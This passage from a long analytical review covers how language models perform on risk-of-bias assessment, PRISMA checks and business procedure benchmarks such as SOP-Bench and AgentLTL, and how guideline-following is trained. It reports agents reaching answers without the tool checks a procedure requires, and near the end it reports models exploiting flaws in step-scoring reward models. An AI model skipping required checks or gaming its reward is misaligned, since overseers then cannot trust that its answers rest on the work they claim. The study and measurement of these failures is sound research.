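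| Overall | 65% or 70% | 83% | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Where the table gives two percentages, the first is for trials assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and the second is for trials assessed for the effect of adhering to it. The domain on deviations from treatment was hard for models, as it had been for the human raters Minozzi and colleagues studied. In the last three domains, o3 agreed with the new panel at least as well as the original reviewers did, but the confidence intervals are too wide to show that it did better.

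Nyrhi and colleagues found much lower agreement on the overall rating, with kappas from 0.06 to 0.13, though trained people do little better on RoB 2. The models' ratings were also inconsistent between runs, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.52 when a second researcher repeated the assessments in new sessions.

As before, these percentages need to be compared with the results of a program that gives the same rating every time. The published figures allow this comparison in four cases. In one of them, *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) used RoB 1, the tool's simpler predecessor, and showed the model only the methods section of each paper.

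| Comparison | Model | Same rating every time |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Lai and colleagues: overall rating, effect of assignment | 65% | 75% ("some concerns") |
| Gandhi and colleagues: overall rating | 46% | 48% ("some concerns") |
| Lai and colleagues: domain ratings, "low" or not | 74.5% | 78.6% ("low") |
| Rose and colleagues: overall rating, RoB 1 | 50.7% | 70.7% ("high") |

A program that always answers "low" scores higher than the model in every comparison. But it would find none of the 31 domains that Cochrane had rated worse than "low" in the 29 trials that Lai and colleagues used. The model found 19 of these in its first run and 17 in its second, though it also raised many false alarms about domains that Cochrane had rated "low".

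False alarms were common in other tests too. In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT o3 rated 34% of the trials "high risk", compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. In ROBOTO2, the automatic pipeline rated 101 of 276 trials "high", while experts who reviewed its answers rated only 47 "high". A false alarm in any one domain prevents an overall rating of "low". Suppose a trial deserves "low" in all five domains and a model rates each domain's risk too high 10% of the time. If these errors are independent, the model will rate the trial "low" overall only 59% of the time.

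Models raise some false alarms because they don't find the relevant information. Chintalapati and colleagues report that the stronger models chose "no information" too often, an answer that RoB 2's rules tend to turn into a worse rating. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the full text instead of one retrieved passage raised its F1 score across all signalling questions from 0.60 to 0.71. In the tests by Nyrhi and colleagues, models identified a trial's registration number but didn't retrieve its public protocol, which an assessor needs to detect selective reporting. Missing protocols don't explain most of the disagreement, however, because o3's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05 when the researchers substituted the human rating for the selective-reporting domain wherever the protocol was missing.

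### What the answers to single questions reveal

Lai and colleagues compared the model's reasons with the Cochrane reviewers' for all 74 of their disagreements. In 19, the model and the reviewers had extracted different information from the paper. In the other 55, they judged the same information differently. A person who checks only the quotations and numbers would miss most of these disagreements, although the model wasn't necessarily wrong in all of them.

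Huang, Lai and colleagues scored the signalling questions separately and found average agreement of 83.2% between the model and their panel. The records contain some plain mistakes. For one trial, the model correctly noted that a psychologist had used Excel's random-number function to produce the randomization list, then answered that there was no information about whether the sequence was random. In the domain on missing data, the model sometimes misread how many people had been randomized or had finished the treatment, and these errors carried over into its answers about why data were missing. A checker could find either kind of mistake quickly by comparing the answer with the paper.

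Experts using ROBOTO2 replaced 42.4% of the answers given by its model, GPT-3.5. They replaced about half of the answers on randomization and selective reporting, and about a third of those on missing data and measurement. The model almost never marked information as missing.

In *AUTOFOREST*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a tool that extracts trial results, rates their risk of bias and draws a forest plot, a chart of each trial's result and the pooled estimate. Four clinical experts got 69.4% of the risk-of-bias ratings right by hand and 79.2% by editing the tool's output, which was 63.7% accurate on its own. Using the tool cut their time for the whole task from 70 minutes to 30. Four graduate students got 40.0% right by hand and 65.1% by editing the tool's output, which was 62.5% accurate on its own. With eight participants, these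 figures are rough, but they suggest that experts can improve the tool's ratings much more than novices can.

### Whether a model's ratings follow from its answers

A model can answer every signalling question sensibly and then give a rating that contradicts its answers. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, to measure this. The benchmark covers 860 trials but uses only 201 of them, which provide 626 assessments of separate results, to test consistency with RoB 2. It uses the other 659, with RoB 1, to test whether models cite the right evidence.

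The benchmark measures consistency at three levels. At the question level, it uses the ten questions that apply only under certain conditions, such as 3.2 in the back-pain example. The model passes if it answers "not applicable" exactly when the condition is unmet:

consistent if (answer = "not applicable") ⇔ (condition not met).

For each domain, code applies the benchmark's version of RoB 2's rules to the model's answers and compares the result with the rating the model gave directly. The model's overall rating must equal the worst of its domain ratings. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models.

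| Level | Average over single items | Assessments with no error at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (ten per assessment) | 98.88% | 88.99% |
| Domains (five per assessment) | 87.61% | 46.75% |
| Overall rating (one per assessment) | 99.64% | 99.64% |
| All three levels together | No such figure | 45.13% |

Huang, Tang and colleagues compare two different measures when they say that consistency "collapses" from 98.88% to 45.13%. The first is an average over single questions, and the second is the share of whole assessments with no inconsistencies. The fair comparison is within the right-hand column. At the question level, 88.99% of assessments were faultless, almost exactly what independent errors would produce (0.9888¹⁰ = 89.35%). The big drop comes at the domain level, where only 46.75% of assessments were faultless.

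Most of that drop comes from the domain on deviations from treatment, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating followed from its answers 58.48% of the time. In each of the other four domains, the rating followed between 88% and 99% of the time. If inconsistencies in different domains were independent, the model would be consistent in all five about 47% of the time, close to the actual result, and in the other four about 81% of the time.

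The inconsistent ratings may be partly due to the prompts, as well as to faulty logic. The prompts that Huang, Tang and colleagues published explain when each question applies, but they don't include the rules that turn answers into domain ratings. Any model that hadn't learned those rules in training had to rate the domains without them. A person who had the questions but not Cochrane's flowcharts would probably also give inconsistent ratings.

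The benchmark's version of the rules also looks doubtful in this domain. In one published example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that participants and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that no deviations arose because of the trial, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the domain "low", and the benchmark counted this as an error because its rules give "some concerns". Cochrane's guidance gives "low" for that combination, because knowing the treatment does no harm in this domain if it leads to no deviations. Two of the conditions for asking questions in the domain also differ from those that Chintalapati and colleagues print. In another example, a model rated a trial "high" overall because of "some concerns" in four domains. RoB 2 allows this, but the benchmark marks the model down for it.

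If the scoring code contains the rule in that first example, the 45.13% is too low, but it is hard to say by how much. A mistake in converting a procedure into a benchmark lowers the score of any model that applies the original procedure correctly.

None of these three measures tests whether the answers are correct. A program could score 100% on all three without reading the trials, by giving every trial the same consistent set of 22 answers and matching ratings.

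### Letting code apply the rules

Huang, Tang and colleagues also compared the models' domain ratings with experts' ratings. For eight of the models, they report how often the expert's rating matched the model's direct rating, and how often it matched the rating that code derived from the model's answers.

| Model | Direct rating | Code applied to the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 70.8% |
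| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9% | 58.4% |

The code helped the three weakest models by 20 points or more and the other five by 0 to 5 points. Llama 4 Maverick's direct ratings were far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the two models did equally well when code applied the rules. Maverick had apparently read the papers about as well as Sonnet but rated them badly. MedDEx's rule executor had a similar advantage over a small model.

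Using code didn't reduce overall accuracy for any of the eight models tested. But even the best combination disagreed with the experts on 29% of domain ratings. Some of those disagreements must reflect differences between experts.

Huang, Lai and colleagues had found a larger benefit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only in some domains. For trials assessed for the effect of adhering to treatment, code raised agreement with the panel from 55% to 95% on deviations from treatment, and from 70% to 90% on the overall rating. The panel had rated 19 of these 20 trials "high" for deviations and all 20 "high" overall, so a program that always printed "high" would have scored 95% and 100%. The experiment shows that the model often failed to draw the conclusion its own answers required, but it provides little evidence of whether the combined system can tell good trials from bad ones. Agreement on measurement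 of the outcome rose from 76% to 85%, and the other domains barely changed.

### Correct ratings with the wrong evidence

LogiMed-RoB also tries to count ungrounded answers. For 1,048 ratings made with RoB 1, the benchmark has the sentences that experts chose as evidence. A model reads an extract from the paper, picks sentences and gives a rating. The benchmark then measures the overlap between the two sets of sentences, A and B, as

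J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sentences in both sets divided by the number in either. If the rating is right but the overlap is below 0.8, Huang, Tang and colleagues call it a "blind guess". By this measure, 35.5% of all Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings were blind guesses, and the other models ranged from 31.6% to 48.3%.

The threshold of 0.8 is very strict. If the experts marked one sentence and the model cites that sentence and one more, the overlap is 0.5, so a correct rating counts as a blind guess. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of blind guesses was 46.3% at 0.8 but only 3.1% at a threshold of 0.1. Most of the ratings counted as guesses at 0.8 therefore cited at least some of the experts' evidence.

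Even zero overlap with the experts' evidence doesn't prove that the model guessed. In an example about missing outcome data, the experts cited one sentence, about the trial's plan to recruit 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead cited two sentences about how the investigators handled missing data and which participants they analysed. Its evidence seems more relevant than the experts', but the benchmark counts the answer as a blind guess. Papers often mention the same fact in several places, so matching one approved sentence is a poor test of whether an answer has support.

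When models in the benchmark found nearly the same evidence as the experts, they still gave a different rating in 18.6% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 22% to 40% for the others. In one case, the model and the experts both cited a sentence saying that the study was open-label, so participants knew which treatment they were getting. The experts rated the risk "low" and the model rated it "high". The sentence doesn't settle the rating, because an open-label design matters more for some outcomes than for others. In another test, one model agreed with the experts' ratings 61.4% of the time when it saw only the sentences they had cited, and 64.2% when it saw the surrounding text and chose its own evidence. This small difference doesn't support the idea that a checker needs only the quoted sentence.

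The counts published by Huang, Tang and colleagues don't support their conclusion that strong models often reach the right RoB 2 rating through faulty reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct ratings differed from the derived ones in about 343 of 2,769 cases, yet another table lists 805 cases in which exactly one of the two was correct. Exactly one can be correct only when the two ratings differ, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

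### From screening to analysis

Assessing risk of bias is one of the hardest parts of a review for both people and models. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested otto-SR, a system that uses language models for much more of the review, from the initial search to the final analysis. They compared it with the usual arrangement of two human reviewers.

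| Task | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: eligible studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: ineligible studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The human reviewers missed 18.3% of the eligible studies and otto-SR missed 3.3%, and their rates of false inclusions were almost the same. Screening suits this approach because the review's authors write the eligibility criteria in advance and the system applies them to one study at a time. A person can check a single decision against the criteria and the paper, and can check most extracted data against a definite source in the text.

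Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane database. They finished in two days and estimate that the work would normally take about 12 work-years. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found a median of two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

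These changes matter, but the new conclusions aren't necessarily right. Whether a missed study belongs in a review can be a matter of judgement, and one badly conducted trial can push a pooled result across the threshold for significance. Before relying on the updated results, reviewers would have to examine the added studies and assess their risk of bias, which is manageable with a median of two per review. Checking for studies that the system wrongly left out is harder, because reviewers would have to search thousands of rejected records for a few mistakes.

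### Checking reviews against PRISMA

Models can also check whether a finished review reports what PRISMA requires. *Large Language Models for Automated PRISMA 2020 Adherence Checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 108 openly licensed systematic reviews. Their accuracy was 45.2% when they received only the manuscript and about 79% when they also received the checklist. The checklist's format made almost no difference. Supplying the checklist was a simple way to improve accuracy substantially, even though PRISMA is well known and was probably in the models' training data.

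The researchers then ran one of the models, Qwen3-Max, on an enlarged set of 120 reviews, where it had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%. If a properly reported item is the positive case, as is usual, the model correctly identified nearly all of the properly reported items but also wrongly accepted about half of those that were missing or incomplete.

Suppose a review reports 20 of PRISMA's 27 items properly and leaves out seven. At these rates, the model would flag four or five items, most of them correctly, but it would also pass three or four of the seven missing items. An editor who rechecked only the flagged items would overlook those, so the items that the model passed need checking too. The editor could do this faster by requiring the model to quote the passage that satisfies each item and then reading the quotes, since the review has no such passage for a missing item.

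## Experiments with business operating procedures

When a language model fills in a RoB 2 form, the main evidence that it read the trial report is what it writes on the form. Business procedures are easier to monitor because many of their steps are actions in other software, such as looking up an order or checking a company's registration. That software can log every action independently of what the model writes, so researchers can count how often a model gives the right answer without carrying out the required steps.

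### SOP-Bench

Much of this research uses *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,411 tasks from Amazon in 12 fields, including registering patients, classifying dangerous goods, inspecting aircraft and verifying business customers. An agent (a language model that can call software tools) receives the standard operating procedure (SOP), the facts of one case, and 3 to 26 tools. The tools are simulated and return results the developers stored in advance. Some are irrelevant to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37% of the video-annotation tasks when it had only the six relevant tools, and 20.8% when it also had 20 irrelevant ones.

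The main score is the share of tasks with the right final answer. It equals the share of tasks that the agent marks as complete multiplied by the share of those with the right answer. Neither factor depends on whether the agent followed the SOP.

The two versions of *SOP-Bench* differ on where its SOPs came from. The first (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) says that language models generated them and that none represented a real organization's procedures. The 2026 version says that industry experts drafted them from real procedures and a language model refined the drafts. Yet the ten SOPs that appear in both versions have the same lengths, so the texts probably didn't change. On either account, the developers prepared the SOPs for a benchmark and deliberately added ambiguity and irrelevant detail, rather than using documents that a company's staff had already worked from for years.

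Scores on the benchmark also depend on much more than the model. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 solved 27% of the tasks with one agent design and 48% with another. In 2026, the same model averaged about 65% with both designs. Three procedures had been added to the benchmark in the meantime, but they couldn't explain the increase even if the model had solved all their tasks. Most of the improvement must therefore come from changes to the tools, the test data or the agent software.

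### Delivering an SOP one step at a time

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, used SOP-Bench to test what happens when an agent can't see the whole procedure. They ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models: the small Ministral 3 8B and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model worked from the same SOP in two ways. In the first, the prompt contained the whole SOP and the model decided what to do next. In the second, a server released one step at a time, and the model carried out each step and reported the result before receiving the next. These reports form the step records.

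Schabert and Peters measured adherence from the log of tool calls. If N is the set of tools that a case requires and C is the set that the model called, then

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|.

A run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. For example, if a case requires eight tools, a run must call at least four of them to be adherent. A right answer from a run below the threshold is ungrounded. *Grounded accuracy* is the share of all runs that are both adherent and right, while raw accuracy counts every right answer.

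The two differ widely in DeepSeek's results on the 90 tasks for "know your business", the procedure for verifying business customers.

| | Whole SOP | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 73 | 35 |
| Right, with at least half the required tools | 37 | 35 |
| Right, with fewer than half (ungrounded) | 36 | 0 |
| Raw accuracy | 81% | 39% |
| Grounded accuracy | 41% | 39% |

When DeepSeek received the whole SOP at once, nearly half of its right answers were ungrounded. Delivering the SOP step by step eliminated those answers but didn't replace them with grounded ones, so raw accuracy fell by more than half while grounded accuracy hardly changed. This drop would matter little to a bank that must run the checks by law, because it couldn't have relied on the 36 ungrounded answers, but it would matter a lot to a company that only wanted to know which customers were genuine.

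Schabert and Peters say the model produced such answers without running any of the prescribed checks, but their measure shows only that it ran fewer than half of them.

### Gains and costs

Across 12 procedures, the changes were much smaller than in that example. The table gives each figure first for delivering the whole SOP at once, then for delivering it step by step. Raw accuracy here is grounded accuracy plus the share of ungrounded answers.

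| Model | Adherence | Ungrounded answers, as a share of trials | Grounded accuracy | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 61.0% → 67.5% | 65.5% → 67.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 81.7% → 79.2% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 86.9% → 82.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 85.5% → 83.8% | 87.8% → 84.0% |

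All four models followed the procedure more often, and ungrounded answers almost disappeared, but this lowered the three larger models' raw accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 points. DeepSeek's whole drop came from the loss of ungrounded answers. GLM and Kimi also gave fewer grounded right answers, although only GLM's decline was statistically significant. Ministral gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy, but about two thirds of that gain came from the fall in ungrounded answers, and its rise in raw accuracy could be due to chance.

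Delivery in steps also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the system sent the growing conversation to the model again at every step. A Kimi run cost 4.4 cents instead of 2.1 and took 81 seconds instead of 37. Schabert and Peters expect that caching, which avoids reprocessing the repeated text, would cut this cost substantially.

Much of the benefit of step-by-step delivery comes from one fraud-detection procedure, "traffic spoofing". Ministral's grounded accuracy on it rose from 6% with the whole SOP to 64% with separate steps, and DeepSeek's rose from 9% to 68%. If every procedure counts equally, Ministral's average gain is 6.1 points with traffic spoofing and only 1.4 without it. DeepSeek's average shows no change with traffic spoofing and a loss of 5.4 points without it. Step-by-step delivery is therefore most useful when a model would otherwise ignore the procedure, and an organization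 could check for this by running a few dozen cases.

The largest losses were in procedures with many branches. On video classification, for example, grounded accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points. SOP-Bench has two versions of a procedure for detecting abuse of referral rewards. The four models lost an average of 6.4 points on the simple version, which has three tools and three possible outcomes, and 14.0 points on the complex version, which has six tools and seven possible penalties. A model given only the current step can't check whether a later branch would fit the case better.

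For the larger models, there may be a simpler way to deal with ungrounded answers. Tool calls are logged under both arrangements, so an organization could give the model the whole SOP and send any run with too few calls to a person. With Kimi, this would flag 5.5% of runs, and 90.4% of the remaining answers would be right, compared with 84.9% of its adherent runs under step-by-step delivery. However, the log doesn't record what the model concluded at each step, so a person checking a wrong answer would have less information.

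Shortcuts also usually failed. Given the whole SOP, Ministral was right in about 19% of the runs where it didn't follow the procedure, and Kimi in about 42%. Other agents work without a supplied procedure. In *SupChain-Bench*, Guan, Liu and Cao got their best tool-calling results from an agent that wrote its own.

### Problems with measuring adherence

The threshold of half the required tools is lenient, and the result for strong models depends on it. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. The measure also does not account for the order of the calls, the information the model passed to each tool, or whether it used the results, so a model that called every tool and then guessed would count as fully adherent.

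A better measure would need a list of the tools that each case requires, which SOP-Bench doesn't provide. Schabert and Peters tried to infer the lists from correct runs. Whether the lists came from whole-SOP or step-by-step runs, they made the other delivery method look worse by about the same amount. Only two of the 12 procedures had answer keys detailed enough to settle the matter independently. The reduction in ungrounded answers held under every definition for Ministral, but not for the larger models.

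For two branching procedures, customer service and video classification, the main comparison used lists inferred from whole-SOP runs. Without those two procedures, Ministral's gain in grounded accuracy rises to 8.8 points and DeepSeek's to 5.0, while GLM and Kimi show no significant change. Excluding them removes a possible bias against step-by-step delivery, but it also removes the procedure on which step-by-step delivery did worst.

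Besides hiding later steps, the server added instructions to each step that were missing from the whole-SOP prompt, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. These instructions might explain part of the gain. A fairer test would include them in both versions. Another would deliver short steps but let the model see later ones.

### Rewriting the SOP

How the SOP was written mattered much more than how the model received it. Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote the SOPs using the keywords of RFC 2119, a 1997 document that defines words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY for internet standards. The keywords alone made almost no difference in early trials. The successful rewrites also named the tool for each step and the information to give that tool, stated exact thresholds, and covered unusual cases.

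The refund SOP from the beginning, which allows refunds on unopened items bought within 30 days, might be rewritten like this: "You MUST call get_order with the order number. If days_since_purchase is 30 or less and seal_intact is true, you MUST call refund_card. If get_order finds no order, you MUST NOT issue a refund and MUST call notify_supervisor." The new version specifies that day 30 counts, that "unopened" means the seal is intact, and what the agent must do when the order is missing.

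Schabert and Peters compared the versions using DeepSeek V3.2. These are averages over 12 procedures.

| What the model received | Raw accuracy | Grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original SOP | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original SOP and a description of the tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten SOP, whole | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten SOP, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The rewrite raised grounded accuracy by almost 18 points, and giving this model the rewritten SOP in steps added nothing more. A separate description of the tools hardly helped, so the benefit probably came from naming each tool where it is used, from the thresholds and from the unusual cases. No experiment tested these changes separately. Some of the corrections also removed conflicts between an SOP and the benchmark's software. A company would see that kind of gain only if its SOPs had similar errors.

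Rewriting the instructions more clearly made the system more accurate, but it also raised the share of DeepSeek's right answers that were ungrounded from 0.3% to 5.1%. The new instructions gave exact thresholds, so the model could sometimes work out the answer from the facts of the case without making the prescribed tool calls.

### How step records exposed bad steps

In pilot runs, models scored 14 points lower on customer service when they received the SOP one step at a time than when they received it whole. The step records pointed to steps 9 and 10, which decide whether a case is resolved or needs escalation. The SOP listed the conditions for escalation first, so models chose "escalated" before they considered "resolved". An AI agent given the records of the failed runs moved "resolved" to the top in under a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points. A second problem remained in how step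 9 handled its conditions.

A person with only the final answers would have seen many wrongly escalated cases and would have had to read whole conversations to find out why. Even after the repair, DeepSeek's grounded accuracy on customer service fell from 85% to 69% with step-by-step delivery in the main experiment.

These repairs make the two arrangements harder to compare. Both used the corrected SOPs, but Schabert and Peters found the errors only through step-by-step runs and did not search for errors in the same way with whole-SOP conversations. The pilots also used the same tasks as the final test. Schabert and Peters reran every task after the corrections, but the SOPs may fit those tasks better than they would fit new ones.

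The records also revealed a fault in the benchmark. In a warehouse procedure, a simulated tool determines whether a package's barcode matches by checking whether the order number is even. Its result contradicts the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on the tool's result could be right at most 58.7% of the time. DeepSeek scored 45% when it followed the steps. It scored 57% with the whole SOP because it ignored the tool and read the correct value from the case data.

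Schabert and Peters excluded this procedure and present it as an example of misleading accuracy. It also shows the risk of strict adherence. The shortcut gave better answers because the tool was broken. A sensible clerk who saw the tool contradict the paperwork would have stopped to ask, but none of the steps told the agent to compare the two.

### Rules about the order of steps

Coverage can't distinguish a refund issued after the required check from one issued before it. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, test order as well, using temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. One of their rules is

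G(search → F cite).

G means "at every point in the run", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later point". The rule therefore requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. A run that searches, reads a file and cites it satisfies the rule. A run that searches, cites, searches again and stops breaks it, because no citation follows the second search. A run that never searches also satisfies the rule, so a procedure that must include a search needs a second rule requiring one.

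Software can enforce some rules while the agent is working. If a rule forbids refunds before an order lookup, the software can block an early refund. It can't enforce the citation rule this way, because the agent could still add a citation at any point before the run ends.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If the rules have weights 4, 3 and 1 and a run breaks only the second, it scores 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. No language model has to judge the run, so the same log always gets the same score.

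Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on invented procedures with loops and branches. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't rely on knowledge of the subject. They ran each model in three settings. The first had no enforcement. In the second, which used warnings, the software blocked a violation but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it. In the third, which used a limit, repeated violations of one rule ended the run.

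| Model | Compliance: alone → warnings | Right answers: alone → warnings | Right answers: limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 → 0.72 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 → 0.96 | 50.8% → 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 → 0.83 | 43.3% → 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 → 0.87 | 55.6% → 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 → 0.90 | 98.9% → 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 → 0.82 | 94.4% → 71.1% | 64.4% |
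| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 82.8% → 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez write that warnings also improved most models' accuracy, but in their figures it fell for five. The average rose by about two points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. The limit lowered accuracy for all seven. As in Schabert and Peters's experiment, the models that already did well lost the most.

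Some of the blocked calls were probably harmless. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the check on overall order only 15% of the time, yet 94.4% of its answers were right. The arithmetic tools keep no memory between calls, so the order of two calls can't affect the answer unless one uses the other's result. But the rules come from a single correct run of each task and require that run's order. This is the path multiplicity problem again, and here it lowered accuracy as well as scores. Companies should restrict such rules to cases where order matters, such as a check that must precede an irreversible payment.

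The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simple tasks. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The reward also depended on whether the answer was right and how similar the run was to a correct one, so the gain can't be attributed to the compliance score alone.

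A separate experiment suggests that ungrounded answers come from models recalling their training data. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions were defined in 16 public software projects. An answer counted as grounded only if every file and function it named appeared in a file the model had opened. By this strict test, no model gave answers that were both right and grounded more than about 4% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy was 52% on popular projects and 24% on obscure ones, which is consistent with models recalling well-known code. The obscure projects also differ in size and complexity, so the experiment can't prove this explanation. If the explanation is right, a company should expect ungrounded answers to be least accurate on its own private records, which no model was trained on.

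### Wide procedures and deep procedures

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) built 397 tasks from real company procedures. The tasks cover 23 common kinds of work, such as taking restaurant bookings and classifying complaints, and come from 300,000 logged requests that departments of Meituan, a Chinese services company, had sent to language models. The procedures average about 5,000 tokens, or several pages of text. Wang and colleagues removed contradictions so that each task had one right answer, but kept other flaws in the logic.

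Wang and colleagues divide the procedures into wide and deep ones. A *wide* procedure has at most three levels but many options at each, with 58 possible endpoints on average. A *deep* procedure has a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. An answer in the required format scores 0.2 even if it is wrong, so the published averages overstate accuracy. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, scored 0.64 on deep procedures and 0.32 on wide ones, which means that it got roughly 55% and 15% of the answers right. The models date from 2025, and the test used cases that had caused trouble for staff, so models would probably do better on ordinary cases.

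In wide procedures, models picked the wrong option from a long list. In deep ones, they skipped steps because they wrongly treated the conditions for a later step as already met. Models had trouble with priority rules in both. If steps 3 and 9 both applied and the SOP gave step 9 precedence, models often chose step 3.

Many failures came from misunderstanding the conversation. In one, a customer threatened to file a complaint but then let the matter go "this time", and models still recorded a complaint. In another, a driver said "yes" while the car's navigation system was giving spoken directions, and models missed it. Wang and colleagues counted 145 to 166 such errors for each of the three best models, almost as many as the 151 to 177 errors in following the procedure. Calculation errors were less common, at 60 to 63.

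They then simplified the tasks in stages to see which errors would go away. In one procedure, the model had to work out whether a service agent had taken too long to reply. With the full SOP, Claude Opus 4 was right 40% of the time. When they removed the SOP and asked only about the delay, all three models reached 90%. The models also made far fewer errors in choosing a route when the question concerned a single rule. But accuracy on sarcasm levelled off at about 70%, even when the models were asked directly only about the customer's attitude.

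These results help explain why step-by-step delivery had mixed effects. Small steps reduce the number of rules a model has to consider at once, which should help with calculations and long lists of options. But in the simplified tasks, the researchers had already picked out the relevant rule. Schabert and Peters's server couldn't do that because it didn't use the results of earlier steps to choose the next one. They suggest adding this ability, which would make the server more like MedDEx's rule executor, in which code chooses the branch and the model supplies the facts.

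Even that wouldn't stop a model from mistaking a sarcastic "sounds amazing" for interest in an offer. But the step record would at least show the customer's words beside the model's reading of them, so a person could spot that mistake more easily than a wrong choice among 58 endpoints.

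## Training models to follow guidelines

In the business experiments, the agents had a copy of the procedure while they worked. A developer can also train a model to follow a procedure without a copy. Most experiments of this kind use clinical guidelines. Teaching a model to write out a guideline's steps improved its answers in some cases and made them much worse in others.

A developer could train a model to answer the missing-data questions from the back-pain example in three ways. With *imitation*, the model learns to reproduce worked examples word for word, including the four answers (no, no, yes, yes), the reasons and the rating "high risk". With *step rewards*, the model writes an assessment, a person or program scores each of the four answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring work more likely. With *generated cases*, code invents the facts of a trial, such as one missing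 3% of its scores, and applies the procedure to find the rating. The model earns a reward only if its rating matches the code's.

The two kinds of reward are simple to write down:

R_answer = 1 if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise

R_steps = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the score of step t

If a model gets three of the four questions right but the rating wrong, its answer reward is 0, while its step reward, with one point per question, is 3. The answer reward doesn't show which step went wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes this difficulty to the sparseness of such rewards. Step rewards reduce the difficulty, but someone has to define and score the steps.

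### Step rewards in mathematics

Early comparisons of feedback on answers with feedback on reasoning steps used mathematics, where right answers are easy to obtain. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. Getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) was published with PRM800K, a large set of human judgements of single steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this work showed that supervising steps could improve mathematical reasoning.

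The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless trained its reasoning model R1 (2025) mainly on whether final answers were right. Its researchers had tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. When they used a second model to score the steps, the model being trained could exploit flaws in the scoring, and retraining the scoring model to prevent this took extra computing.

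A codified procedure largely settles what the steps are and sometimes supplies a test for them, but it doesn't prevent a model from gaming the scores it is trained on. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal (2026) trained models directly on the combined scores from a step-scoring model. Those scores rose, while the scores from a program that verified the answers stayed flat.

### Scoring the steps of medical reasoning

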